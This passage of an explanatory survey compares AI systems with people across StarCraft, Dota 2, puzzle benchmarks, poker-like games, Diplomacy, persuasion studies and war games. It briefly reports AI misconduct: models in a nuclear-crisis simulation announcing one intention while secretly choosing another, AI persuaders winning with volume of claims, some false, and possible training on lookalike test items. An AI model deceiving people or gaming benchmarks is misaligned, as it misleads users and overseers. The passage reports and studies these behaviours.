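- Main agents try to beat everyone. They play against themselves and against saved copies of all the league's agents.
- Main exploiters play against the main agents and look for weaknesses in them. They don't need to be good at the game in general.
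- League exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat.

The league saves a copy of an exploiter when the exploiter wins more than 70 per cent of its games against its targets, or after a fixed amount of training. The main agents then have to learn to beat the copy. A main exploiter then restarts from a network that imitates human players and searches for another weakness. The researchers use each successful exploiter as an adversarial policy to correct weaknesses in the agents it beats.

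The league also gives main agents more games against opponents they struggle to beat. If an agent beats a saved opponent with probability x, that opponent's share of these games is proportional to (1 − x)^p, where p sets how strongly the weighting favours difficult opponents. With p = 2 and three opponents that the agent beats 90, 50 and 20 per cent of the time, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. The third opponent therefore gets about 71 per cent of the games and the first about 1 per cent. This means the agent plays many games against a strange strategy that beats it, even if that strategy is rare in the league.

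In tests on one map with one race, main agents trained without exploiters reached a rating of 1,540 on the researchers' own scale. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. An agent trained by self-play alone won 46 per cent of its games against its toughest past version. Adding games against difficult past opponents to the training raised that figure to 71 per cent.

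AlphaStar also depended heavily on human ideas. Its networks began by imitating 971,000 recorded games, and during training they kept receiving rewards for following strategies that people had used. Without human data, its rating in the test setup was 149, below the game's "very easy" built-in opponent at 418. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units plays worse when it first tries aircraft, so it is unlikely to discover a good air strategy by chance. AlphaZero and Ataraxos needed no human data to learn their games.

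### AlphaStar under human-like limits

Later in 2019, DeepMind publicly tested a version of AlphaStar with added limits, which TLO, by then a member of the team, had approved. AlphaStar had to use a camera and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds. It took about 110 milliseconds to process an observation and act, and the time of its next observation was set in advance, on average 370 milliseconds later. If these gaps were equal, it would take about 295 milliseconds on average to react to an unexpected event, and uneven gaps make that average longer.

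The table compares AlphaStar's effective actions per minute with those of people on the public ladder. "Near-peak" is the rate that a player exceeds only 0.1 per cent of the time.

| Race | AlphaStar's average | People's average | AlphaStar's near-peak | People's near-peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 | 174 | 487 | 671 |
| Protoss | 187 | 165 | 503 | 739 |
| Zerg | 211 | 205 | 655 | 1,259 |

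AlphaStar was slightly faster than people on average but slower in bursts. It still had some advantages in precision, such as the ability to select any group of units anywhere on the map, though TLO thought humans could achieve similar control.

Under these limits AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players. Its final ratings were 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. Vinyals and colleagues put TLO's rating at 6,334. By the ladder's formula, a player with that rating would win about 54 per cent of games against the Protoss agent and more against the other two, so AlphaStar's play was very strong but not superhuman.

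DeepMind had estimated the rating of the agents that beat MaNa at nearly 7,000. That figure is only roughly comparable with the lower ladder rating, because those agents played only one race on one map and the estimate came largely from games between programs. Still, the gap suggests that bursts of speed and a view of the whole map contributed a good deal to the 10–0 result. The camera also made a difference in another test, where a network that only imitated people beat a strong built-in opponent in 96 per cent of games without the camera and 87 per cent with it.

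More speed did not always make AlphaStar stronger, however. Vinyals and colleagues trained agents with different limits on their actions.

| Limit on actions, compared with the normal one | Rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Halving the number of actions barely weakened the agent, so most of its strength did not depend on a high click rate. Agents allowed more actions may have done worse because they spent their training refining unit control instead of learning varied strategies. The opponents in this test were programs, so the result doesn't show how well people would do against an agent with no limit.

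The ladder was also a poor test for weaknesses because AlphaStar, like DeepNash at Stratego, played anonymously against people who had no chance to study it. The researchers stopped an earlier round of games after players had identified AlphaStar. They acknowledge that they did not measure how well it would withstand repeated attempts to exploit it. In *AlphaStar*, DeepMind's October 2019 post about these results, MaNa said he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

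### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls one hero, who grows stronger by collecting gold and experience. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, used five copies of one network, one per hero. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that OpenAI Five trained for ten months, playing 80 per cent of its games against itself and 20 per cent against older versions. Its training used no exploiters. It supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and handwritten rules handled tasks such as buying items.

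| Date | Opponent | Result for OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Team of commentators | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars | 0–1 against each |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 |

In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost five games, which lasted 36 to 53 minutes, and won three, which lasted 17 to 25. At that stage it looked for large group battles early and had no good way to recover if they failed. The Wire noted that OpenAI Five's heroes seemed to avoid splitting up, although the map is large and a team often has to cover several areas at once. Just before the last two losses, the researchers cut the number of couriers, which carry items to the heroes. OpenAI did not blame this change for the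 losses, and Team Secret had beaten OpenAI Five twice before it.

The program then won all 12 of its listed games from October to April, two of which lasted more than 48 minutes. It had acted on every fourth frame throughout, so faster reactions probably don't explain the improvement. The researchers had doubled the size of the network's memory and trained the network for much longer. They also gradually extended the period over which future rewards counted in training, from one minute to 14. In a separate test, an agent trained with a three-minute period became stronger when they continued its training with periods of 6 to 12 minutes. This is good evidence that OpenAI Five gained from longer-term planning as well as from winning fights.

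OpenAI Five kept some advantages in speed and information. It reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 for people in simple laboratory tests, and people probably take longer during a game. It also received about 16,000 values describing the game at every step, including details that a person has to click to see. Its heroes attacked at low health more often than human players do, and Berner and colleagues say it judged precisely when the risk was worth taking. This decision takes judgement, but exact data on health and damage make it much easier.

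### Four days of open play

Clever strategies could beat an earlier one-against-one bot, so OpenAI tested whether the same was true of OpenAI Five by letting anyone challenge it online from 18 to 21 April 2019. It played 3,193 teams in 7,257 games, winning 7,215 and losing 42. The wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, usually when it was losing or disliked the choice of heroes. OpenAI Five won 99 per cent of the remaining games.

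Only 29 teams beat OpenAI Five. The first was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, which won in 45 minutes, according to ONE Esports. GamesBeat reported that those 29 teams won only 24 per cent of their games against it.

One team won ten games in a row by split-pushing, in which players spread out to attack buildings in different parts of the map and avoid large battles. A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts, so this team had almost certainly found a real weakness. That weakness may be related to the reluctance to split up that observers had noticed the previous August. The other 28 winning teams shared 32 wins, so most won just once. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) mentions three other teams that won three in a row, but these totals leave room for at most two.

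OpenAI had switched off learning during the event, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*. The program therefore could not adapt to split-pushing, and a team that found a winning approach could repeat it. Libratus, by contrast, repaired some of its gaps overnight. Further training might have fixed OpenAI Five's weakness too. Later in 2019, OpenAI trained a second agent with about a fifth of the computing power. It won over 98 per cent of its games against OpenAI Five, though nobody reported testing it against split-pushing.

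### Work since 2019

*FootsiesGym* (2026) presents a simple fighting game for studying how reaction speed changes play. Researchers can set the delay between a program's choice and its action. With no delay, the program reacts to whatever the opponent does. With a longer delay, it can't respond to some attacks in time and has to predict them, and with a very long delay, play becomes nearly random. A contest at human reaction speed therefore tests prediction much more than one in which the program reacts instantly.

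Programmers can also now imitate human delays in more detail than they did in 2019. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) gives agents separate delays for thinking, moving and recovering before the next decision. The delays vary from moment to moment, with occasional long lapses, and the agents can't detect very small changes in movement. The researchers built these agents to cooperate with people, but the same limits would make a contest fairer.

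General-purpose language models, by contrast, have been too slow. In *Orak* (2025), three models played StarCraft II with the game paused while they generated each response, and then in real time. At the hard level, all three scored zero in real time. At the easy level, all three had perfect scores with pauses, but only GPT-4o kept its score in real time. GPT-4o took 27 seconds per step, and in that time a typical Protoss player on the ladder where AlphaStar played would have made about 75 effective actions. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

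The most direct test would be a match proposed for 2026. In November 2025 Elon Musk challenged the best human team at League of Legends, a five-against-five game similar to Dota 2, to play Grok 5, a model from his company xAI. *TLoL* (2025) reports that Grok would watch the monitor through a camera, see no better than a person with normal eyesight, and react and click no faster than a person. Sheep Esports reported that T1, the reigning world champions, accepted. Outlook Respawn's *Faker Confident That T1 Can Beat Musk's Grok 5 AI* (2025) says that their star player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, expected to win through instinct, teamwork and experience. Neither side appears to have announced a result by early October 2026. The proposed rules would remove more of the machine's physical advantages than either of the 2019 tests did, although they don't limit how accurately it can click.

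## Unfamiliar games and general-purpose models

AlphaZero, Libratus, Ataraxos and OpenAI Five had all practised a single game for far longer than any person could. Yet a person can play a new board game sensibly within a few minutes of hearing the rules. The strongest claim for human flexibility therefore concerns situations that neither side has trained for.

### Long practice and quick learning

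A rating measures how well a player plays, regardless of how much practice it took. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed judging a system's intelligence by how efficiently it learns new skills, a standard by which AlphaZero would do badly.

However, AlphaZero played its 44 million training games of chess in about nine hours. If a person and a machine both receive the rules of a new game the evening before a contest, the machine may have played millions of games by morning. To do this, it needs a fast and accurate simulation to practise in. As NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* points out, most modern video games don't provide one, and neither does the real world. Without a simulation, every attempt takes real time, so it matters how much a player learns from each.

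The article summarises a paper in which Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argue that no AI system can learn an arbitrary video game as quickly as a person can. Programs that learn by trial and error become experts only at what they have practised, and changing the colours on the screen can ruin their play. Language models learned mostly from text, not from sequences of moves and results. When they have done well at famous games, they have often relied on software that people wrote specifically for those games.

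Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* adds that people bring years of experience with objects and abstract ideas to a new game. It says a curiosity-driven program may need four million keyboard inputs to finish a game, while people usually work out even entirely new mechanics in under ten hours. The number of inputs exaggerates the difference. At 30 inputs a second, the program would take about 37 hours, roughly four times the ten hours given for people. The two figures also measure different tasks, since finishing a game involves more than working out its mechanics.

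Tests from early 2026 mostly supported Togelius. *AI GameStore* (2026) tested seven models that can process images on short episodes of 100 games adapted from the app charts. On most of the games, the best models scored less than 10 per cent of the human average. In *Playing With AI* (2026), language models completed about 10 per cent of the text adventure Zork on average, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 20 per cent. The models often failed to recognise that their approach wasn't working. Zork dates from 1977 and people have written about it at length, so unfamiliarity alone probably doesn't explain the low scores.

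### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a set of small computer games called ARC-AGI-3 to measure how efficiently people and machines learn something new. The foundation set up its own studio to design games that differ from existing ones and from each other. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games are turn-based, so reflexes don't matter, and they contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. An easy first level introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine several ideas.

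The score depends on the number of actions a player uses. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the machine completes it in a actions, it scores

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

A machine that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first contributes one-fifteenth of the total and the last contributes a third. Only actions count, so the time a model spends thinking between them doesn't affect its score.

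The best model at the release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent, according to the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A model that completed only the first level of a five-level game, at the human baseline, would score 6.7 per cent for that game. It could therefore reach 0.50 per cent overall by doing this in about four of the 55 games in the test set and scoring zero on the rest.

The foundation says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, a figure that follows from how it chose them. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation accepted it only if at least two of them completed every level. The designers revised games that failed this test. The figure therefore does not mean that a typical person solves every game. The baseline also excludes anyone who didn't finish the level. Even so, people learned impressively quickly. Successful attempts took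 a median of 8.1 minutes, including the time people needed to discover the aim of the game.

### Why one model has two scores

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra greatly raised the best score on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 per cent with one harness (the software that passes information between a model and the game) and 99.9 per cent with another.

The two harnesses differ in what they preserve between moves. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra selects which notes to keep after each move and loses the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to preserve that reasoning and condense it when it gets too long. The table shows Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort.

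| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's Standard score is the one to compare with other models' scores. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness. Sol had also gained from better memory; OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping and condensing Sol's reasoning tripled its score.

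The Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for a comparison with people, because a person doesn't forget their train of thought after every move. It also contains no advice about how to play, unlike harnesses designed around particular games. With one such harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one public game but stayed at 0 on another.

At its maximum setting with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that machines able to solve the games would still need more exploration than people. Astra's notes suggest that it avoided this by working out rules from what it saw and recording objects, positions and plans in a compact notation of its own. The games didn't supply a simulation, so when another harness let Astra run code, it wrote small programs to simulate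 each game and checked their predictions against what happened.

People are still far cheaper. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, whereas the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a newer score of 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra with a provider adapter, in results the foundation released on 4 December 2026. Tufa Labs won the separate competition for open-source programs with 72.56 per cent. ARC Prize describes the team's leading entry from June as a small language model that plays by writing and running Python code. Teams built the competition entries specifically for ARC-AGI-3, so their scores are weaker evidence of general flexibility than Astra's.

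None of these games has an opponent. Some contain guards and patrols, but these follow fixed rules that a player can learn, and they don't adapt to counter the player's plan. ARC-AGI-3 therefore tests adaptation to new rules, not strategy against a capable adversary.

### Togelius's argument after these results

Togelius and his colleagues wrote that if a language model faces a game it has not seen before, "the result is almost certain failure". This described the ARC-AGI-3 scores of March 2026 very well but was wrong about this type of game six months later. *ARC-AGI-3* also said in spring 2026 that even the latest reasoning models had limited ability to cover new domains.

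OpenAI may have trained Astra on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company can generate huge numbers of lookalike puzzles and train on the solutions, and the foundation believes that this happened, perhaps unintentionally, with its two earlier tests. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' usual colour code without having been given it. The foundation made the private ARC-AGI-3 games different from the public ones to limit this problem, but practice on lookalikes could still explain some of Astra's improvement. People also come to the games with a lifetime of practice with objects, barriers and tools.

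Togelius's own test is much harder. He and his colleagues want a system to win any of the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without having trained on them, in about the playing time a person needs, which may be tens of hours per game. ARC-AGI-3 games take people minutes and always wait for the next move, which many commercial games don't. A model that took 27 seconds a step, as GPT-4o did at StarCraft II, would fail at most action games even if it understood them perfectly.

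Astra's results therefore refute the claim that language models almost always fail at new games, but not the claim that no system can learn any popular video game as fast as a person. They also make the low *AI GameStore* scores a poor guide to current models. The models in that study had particular trouble with memory, planning and learning how a game's world works, and Astra has since done very well on a test of these abilities.

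*Language and Thought* (2025) makes a similar argument and says that systems that learn new video and board games as quickly as people do would prove it wrong. Astra meets this condition for one family of puzzle games if experience is measured by the number of actions. Nobody has shown that a system meets it for video games in general.

### New games with an opponent

*Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025) tested language models on new two-player games, which a language model had written, against programs that had already trained on each game by self-play. The language models lost mostly because their opponents outplayed them, not because they made illegal moves. In one game, a player wins by taking all the opposing pieces or by getting a piece into enemy territory. OpenAI's o1 lost a piece, captured one in return, never moved another of its pieces, and left its own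 territory undefended. The trained program advanced and won. The language models tested are now old, and a person with only the rulebook might also have lost to the trained programs.

GENSTRAT, the set of computer-generated betting games mentioned earlier, is more recent and uses games that neither side has practised. Shadarevian and colleagues wrote a generator that first links phases such as betting, auctions, simultaneous moves and chances to look at cards. It then chooses the deck, hand size, order of play and scoring rules at random, and assembles a rulebook from written descriptions of each component. It rejects games that last too long, favour one seat too heavily or contain phases that almost never happen. Of 12,351 attempts, 2,000 produced acceptable games, and the researchers picked 50 that differed as much as possible.

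One of these games uses only eight cards, the ten, jack, queen and king in two suits. Each player gets three cards and ten chips and pays three chips into the pot. Between the two rounds of betting, a player may look at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50 per cent chance of having to pay a chip. After the betting, if either player holds a pair, both choose Press, Hold or Bluff at the same time. Each hand then scores the sum of its ranks, plus 3 for a pair of jacks and minus 3 for each king. Knowledge of ordinary poker helps a little, but a player has to work out most of the strategy from the rules.

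The researchers used simulations with simple programs to measure five properties of each game:

- State space is the number of different situations a player can face.
- Temporal contingency is how much the best move now depends on what happens later.
- Opponent dependence is how much the best move depends on who the opponent is.
- Information is how much a player gains by planning around their own cards.
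- Precision is how much a slightly wrong move costs.

Nine models played each other in April and May 2026, and three more joined in September. At each turn, a model received the rules, all the information a player in its seat was allowed to see, and a list of legal moves. Each pair played every deal in both seats to reduce the effect of luck. The table shows eight of the twelve models.

| Model | Strength | 95% interval |
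|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 | 0.42 to 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | 0.56 to 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

The difference between two models' strengths predicts the difference between their gains. Astra should therefore finish 3.28 chips ahead of Llama per game, by winning 1.64 chips from it. The top four models are too close to rank.

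The gap between the strongest and weakest models was 5.6 chips on the eight hardest games, compared with 3.3 overall. Part of the increase comes from higher stakes, and adjusting for them reduces the gap to about 1.35 times the overall one. Stronger models had the largest advantage where the best move depended on later events, which suggests that they plan better. The models also ranked in almost the same order on six new games of other types, including a board game, a market and a negotiation (a rank correlation of 0.95), so their skill at new games is fairly general.

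Shadarevian and colleagues did not test people, so GENSTRAT cannot show whether people would learn these games faster or play them better. In the 27 simpler games that the researchers solved exactly, 99.1 per cent of Astra's decisions were as good as any alternative against an equilibrium opponent. Even a person who played these games perfectly would have little room to do better than Astra against such an opponent.

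Exploitation might work better, because the models randomise much less than an equilibrium strategy does, and the strongest almost always give the same answer in the same situation. But in the solved games, a best response to these habits gained only about 0.06 chips a deal against the leading models. That calculation assumes the models play an equilibrium strategy for the rest of their moves, so the true figure could be higher. The hardest games are also too large to solve, and an inventive person would have more opportunities to exploit the models in them.

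### Predicting and influencing an opponent

GENSTRAT also had three language models write complete strategies as computer programs, then had other models play against those programs. The players could read the opposing program in only some matches. For five solved games, GENSTRAT scored each player from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best.

| Player | Opponent's strategy known | Opponent's strategy hidden |
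|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores slightly above 1 are due to chance. The better models could exploit a known strategy almost perfectly, at least in small games. But each match was a single deal and the models had no memory of earlier matches, so they had almost no opportunity to discover a hidden strategy.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used longer series, with 30 consecutive games in each seat. They first examined how an ordinary language model reasons in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck. More than 47 per cent of the model's planning steps rested on unsupported assumptions, such as a guess about the opponent's hand that it reversed one step later. Its estimate of the chance of a given move by the opponent could vary from 10 to 90 per cent in the same situation.

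Their system, SAGE, starts from the equilibrium strategy and departs from it according to an estimate of the opponent's style. For each style z, such as cautious or aggressive, it combines the estimate from all games so far with one from recent games:

b(z) = α·b_all(z) + (1 − α)·b_recent(z)

Suppose an opponent looked 20 per cent likely to be aggressive over the whole series but 80 per cent likely in the last few games. With α = 0.5, the combined estimate is 50 per cent. A lower α makes the estimate respond faster to a real change of style, but also makes a temporary change more likely to distort it. SAGE also uses past games to suggest what the model may have overlooked. The table shows average winnings per game against six fixed styles of opponent.

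| Version | Leduc hold'em | Liar's dice | Goofspiel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | 0.78 | 0.22 | 1.44 |
| With equilibrium advice only | 0.95 | 0.39 | 1.41 |
| With opponent estimates only | 0.93 | 0.20 | 2.05 |
| SAGE | 1.14 | 0.49 | 2.74 |

Opponent estimates helped most in Goofspiel, where players bid for prizes at the same time, and did not help in liar's dice. SAGE's advantage also depended on the opponent. In Leduc, against the version with only equilibrium advice, it lost about 3 chips a game and won 5 of 60 games. This is the familiar trade-off between exploitation and safety, although 60 games are too few to measure the loss precisely.

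Other researchers are training models to predict opponents instead of giving the models advice during play. *Strat-Reasoner* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) has a model write down four things before it moves: what the opponent intended last turn, what the opponent expects it to do now, what it intends to do, and how the opponent will reply. During training, a judge compares these beliefs with the opponent's own written reasoning and next move, and rewards accurate ones. The paper reports an average improvement of 22.1 per cent across several games. The judge needs the opponent's private reasoning, which a real adversary wouldn't reveal, so the model has to apply what it learned to opponents whose reasoning is hidden.

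In *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) try to teach language models to influence an opponent as well as predict it. Ordinary training improves a model's moves without considering how the opponent will change in response. Their method adds a correction that estimates how the model's behaviour will alter what the opponent learns, and how much that will help or hurt the model. One training game is a conversation in which an attacker tries to make a defender say a secret word that only the attacker knows, and the defender wins by identifying the word before saying it. Training on this game and a cooperative one improved two small open models, including on strategic tasks outside the training set. Each model trained with a copy of itself, so an opponent that thinks differently, such as a person, might be harder to influence.

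## Diplomacy, war games and military planning

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe just before the First World War and compete for territories called supply centres. Before each turn they talk in private and make promises, which nothing forces them to keep. They then reveal their moves at the same time. One unit can't normally dislodge another without support, so a player without allies makes little progress. As in six-player poker, an equilibrium strategy guarantees nothing. Players have to judge whom to trust and get others to cooperate, and many people expected these skills to remain human strengths.

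### How Cicero worked

In 2022 Meta's program Cicero reached human level at the full game of Diplomacy, including the conversations between players. Cicero combines a language model with a planner. The planner uses the board and the conversations to predict what the other players will do, and chooses Cicero's moves. If Cicero is playing France, for example, the planner might send a fleet to Portugal and an army to Marseilles. The language model receives these orders and writes messages that fit them. As replies arrive, the planner can revise its predictions and moves.

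*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) reports that Cicero's language model had 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by present standards, and that Cicero needed extensive training on human play. A program trained only against itself might have learned to cooperate in ways that people wouldn't recognise.

Because Cicero's messages followed its plan, it generally did not lie about its own moves. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, says in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that there was a good strategic reason for this. An opponent who knew that Cicero generally did not lie could probably learn something about its plans by asking, although Cicero could still change its moves after sending a message.

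Cicero played 40 games in an online league. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports that it scored over twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game. Meta had not told the other players beforehand that they might face a program. Cicero's opponents, like those of AlphaStar and DeepNash, therefore had no reason to look for its weaknesses.

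### Tactics and talk

The league results don't show whether Cicero won by negotiating well or by choosing good moves. Wongkamjan and colleagues first tested this in 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, the messages were normal conversation, bare statements about moves, or random messages from old games. Statements about moves helped most, but they added only 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, and the true effect could easily be zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Messages therefore made little difference between copies of Cicero, although people might respond to them differently.

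The researchers then ran 24 games with two to four people in each, and told them they would face a program. Copies of Cicero filled the remaining seats, 99 out of 168, and won 20 of the games. The researchers consider this strong evidence of superhuman strategy, but Cicero's advantage was smaller than 20 wins out of 24 suggests, because its copies would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. With equally good players, the copies would win 20 or more games in only about one in 100 such series.

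The final number of supply centres is a fairer measure, because it compares individual players. Cicero finished with an average of 6.0 centres across the seven powers, and people finished with 3.3. The gap was wide for Austria (7.9 to 1.0) and very small for Italy (4.1 to 3.9). Turns lasted only ten minutes, which helps a program that can write quickly to several players. Each copy of Cicero sent about 205 messages, and each person sent about 107.

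People were better at persuasion than Cicero. Before each round of talks, the human players recorded their planned moves, and the researchers read Cicero's plans from its logs. An attempt at persuasion counted as successful if the other player adopted a suggested move they had not already planned.

| Who tried to persuade | Success with people | Success with Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 21.1% | 8.6% |
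| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

The program that detected these attempts in the messages made some mistakes, but probably not enough to explain a difference of two to one. People also lied more to Cicero, marking about 5 per cent of their messages to it as lies, compared with 2 per cent to each other. By the end of a game they could usually tell which opponents were programs.

People were therefore better at persuasion, the part of the game that was supposed to favour them, but they still lost because Cicero's tactics more than made up for its weakness there. An earlier Meta program, Diplodocus, played a version of Diplomacy without messages. Zijlstra saw it repeatedly find strategies that experienced players would usually avoid, such as playing Germany, traditionally an army power, mainly as a naval power. He hesitantly used some of its ideas in his own games.

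### Persuasion by newer models

Cicero's weakness at persuasion is poor evidence of how well current language models persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) compared six newer models with people who had strong reasons to do well. Members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether they were talking to a person or a program. The researchers compared the changes in their ratings with those of people who had chatted with a program about something nonpolitical.

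| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their deficit relative to the AI in the same study shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1, but their own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

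Limiting the AI's speed and message length made a much bigger difference. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take 1.7 points. Much of its advantage therefore came from speed, as in some of AlphaStar's battles, rather than from better arguments. The AI was still a very good persuader, since it tied with coached champions at their own pace.

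The faster AI fit in about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limit. Across all groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People who heard false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

In a separate study, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. But the effects on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

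These conversations were much easier than negotiations with a capable adversary. The people being persuaded were paid volunteers with nothing to lose by changing their minds, and nobody argued the other side. A Diplomacy player expects to be deceived and loses territory by trusting the wrong person. Experienced negotiators might also do better than debaters, especially face to face or with people who already know them.

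### War games with experts and language models

A war game about a modern crisis usually has no result that everyone accepts, whereas a game of Diplomacy has a winner and a survey can measure a change of opinion. Nobody can find out what would have happened if a government had followed the players' advice, and the players may disagree about which outcome would be best. Researchers therefore compare a program's choices with those of experts or ask a referee to grade them, but neither method shows directly whether the choices would have succeeded.

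*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised the US president in a fictional 2026 crisis, in which an American carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. They first set rules for opening fire and for using a new AI-controlled weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams had to plan a response. The researchers designed the game to have no best action.

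GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, so people and models never opposed each other. In each run, one model wrote the discussion of a whole team of six and then chose the team's actions. Of the 21 possible actions, 16 showed no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, a difference of up to about 18 percentage points could go undetected, so the agreement may be looser than these counts suggest.

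GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were all more likely than the experts to order the ships to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also made more use of the AI weapon, but only to find targets. After a cautious first move, 65 per cent of the human teams took aggressive action in the second. The figure was 73 per cent for GPT-4, 85 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o.

Changes to the instructions sometimes had strange effects. The president's priorities were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. Adding them to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at the Chinese vessels. It made GPT-4 and GPT-4o less likely to hold fire until attacked. The models also became more aggressive when they had to write out a discussion before choosing. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts but moved GPT-4o further away.

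Yet there was no measurable difference between the actions chosen by teams of "strict pacifists" and teams of "aggressive sociopaths". The simulated members rarely disagreed, even when instructed to, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". The models could imitate the average choice of a group of experts fairly well, but not the disagreements that might help a real group notice a mistake. All three models are now old, and the researchers expected later ones to produce better discussions.

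### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had more recent models play against each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, through 21 crises. Each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next action. It then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides acted at the same time, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In some games, an accident could turn a chosen action into a more extreme one.

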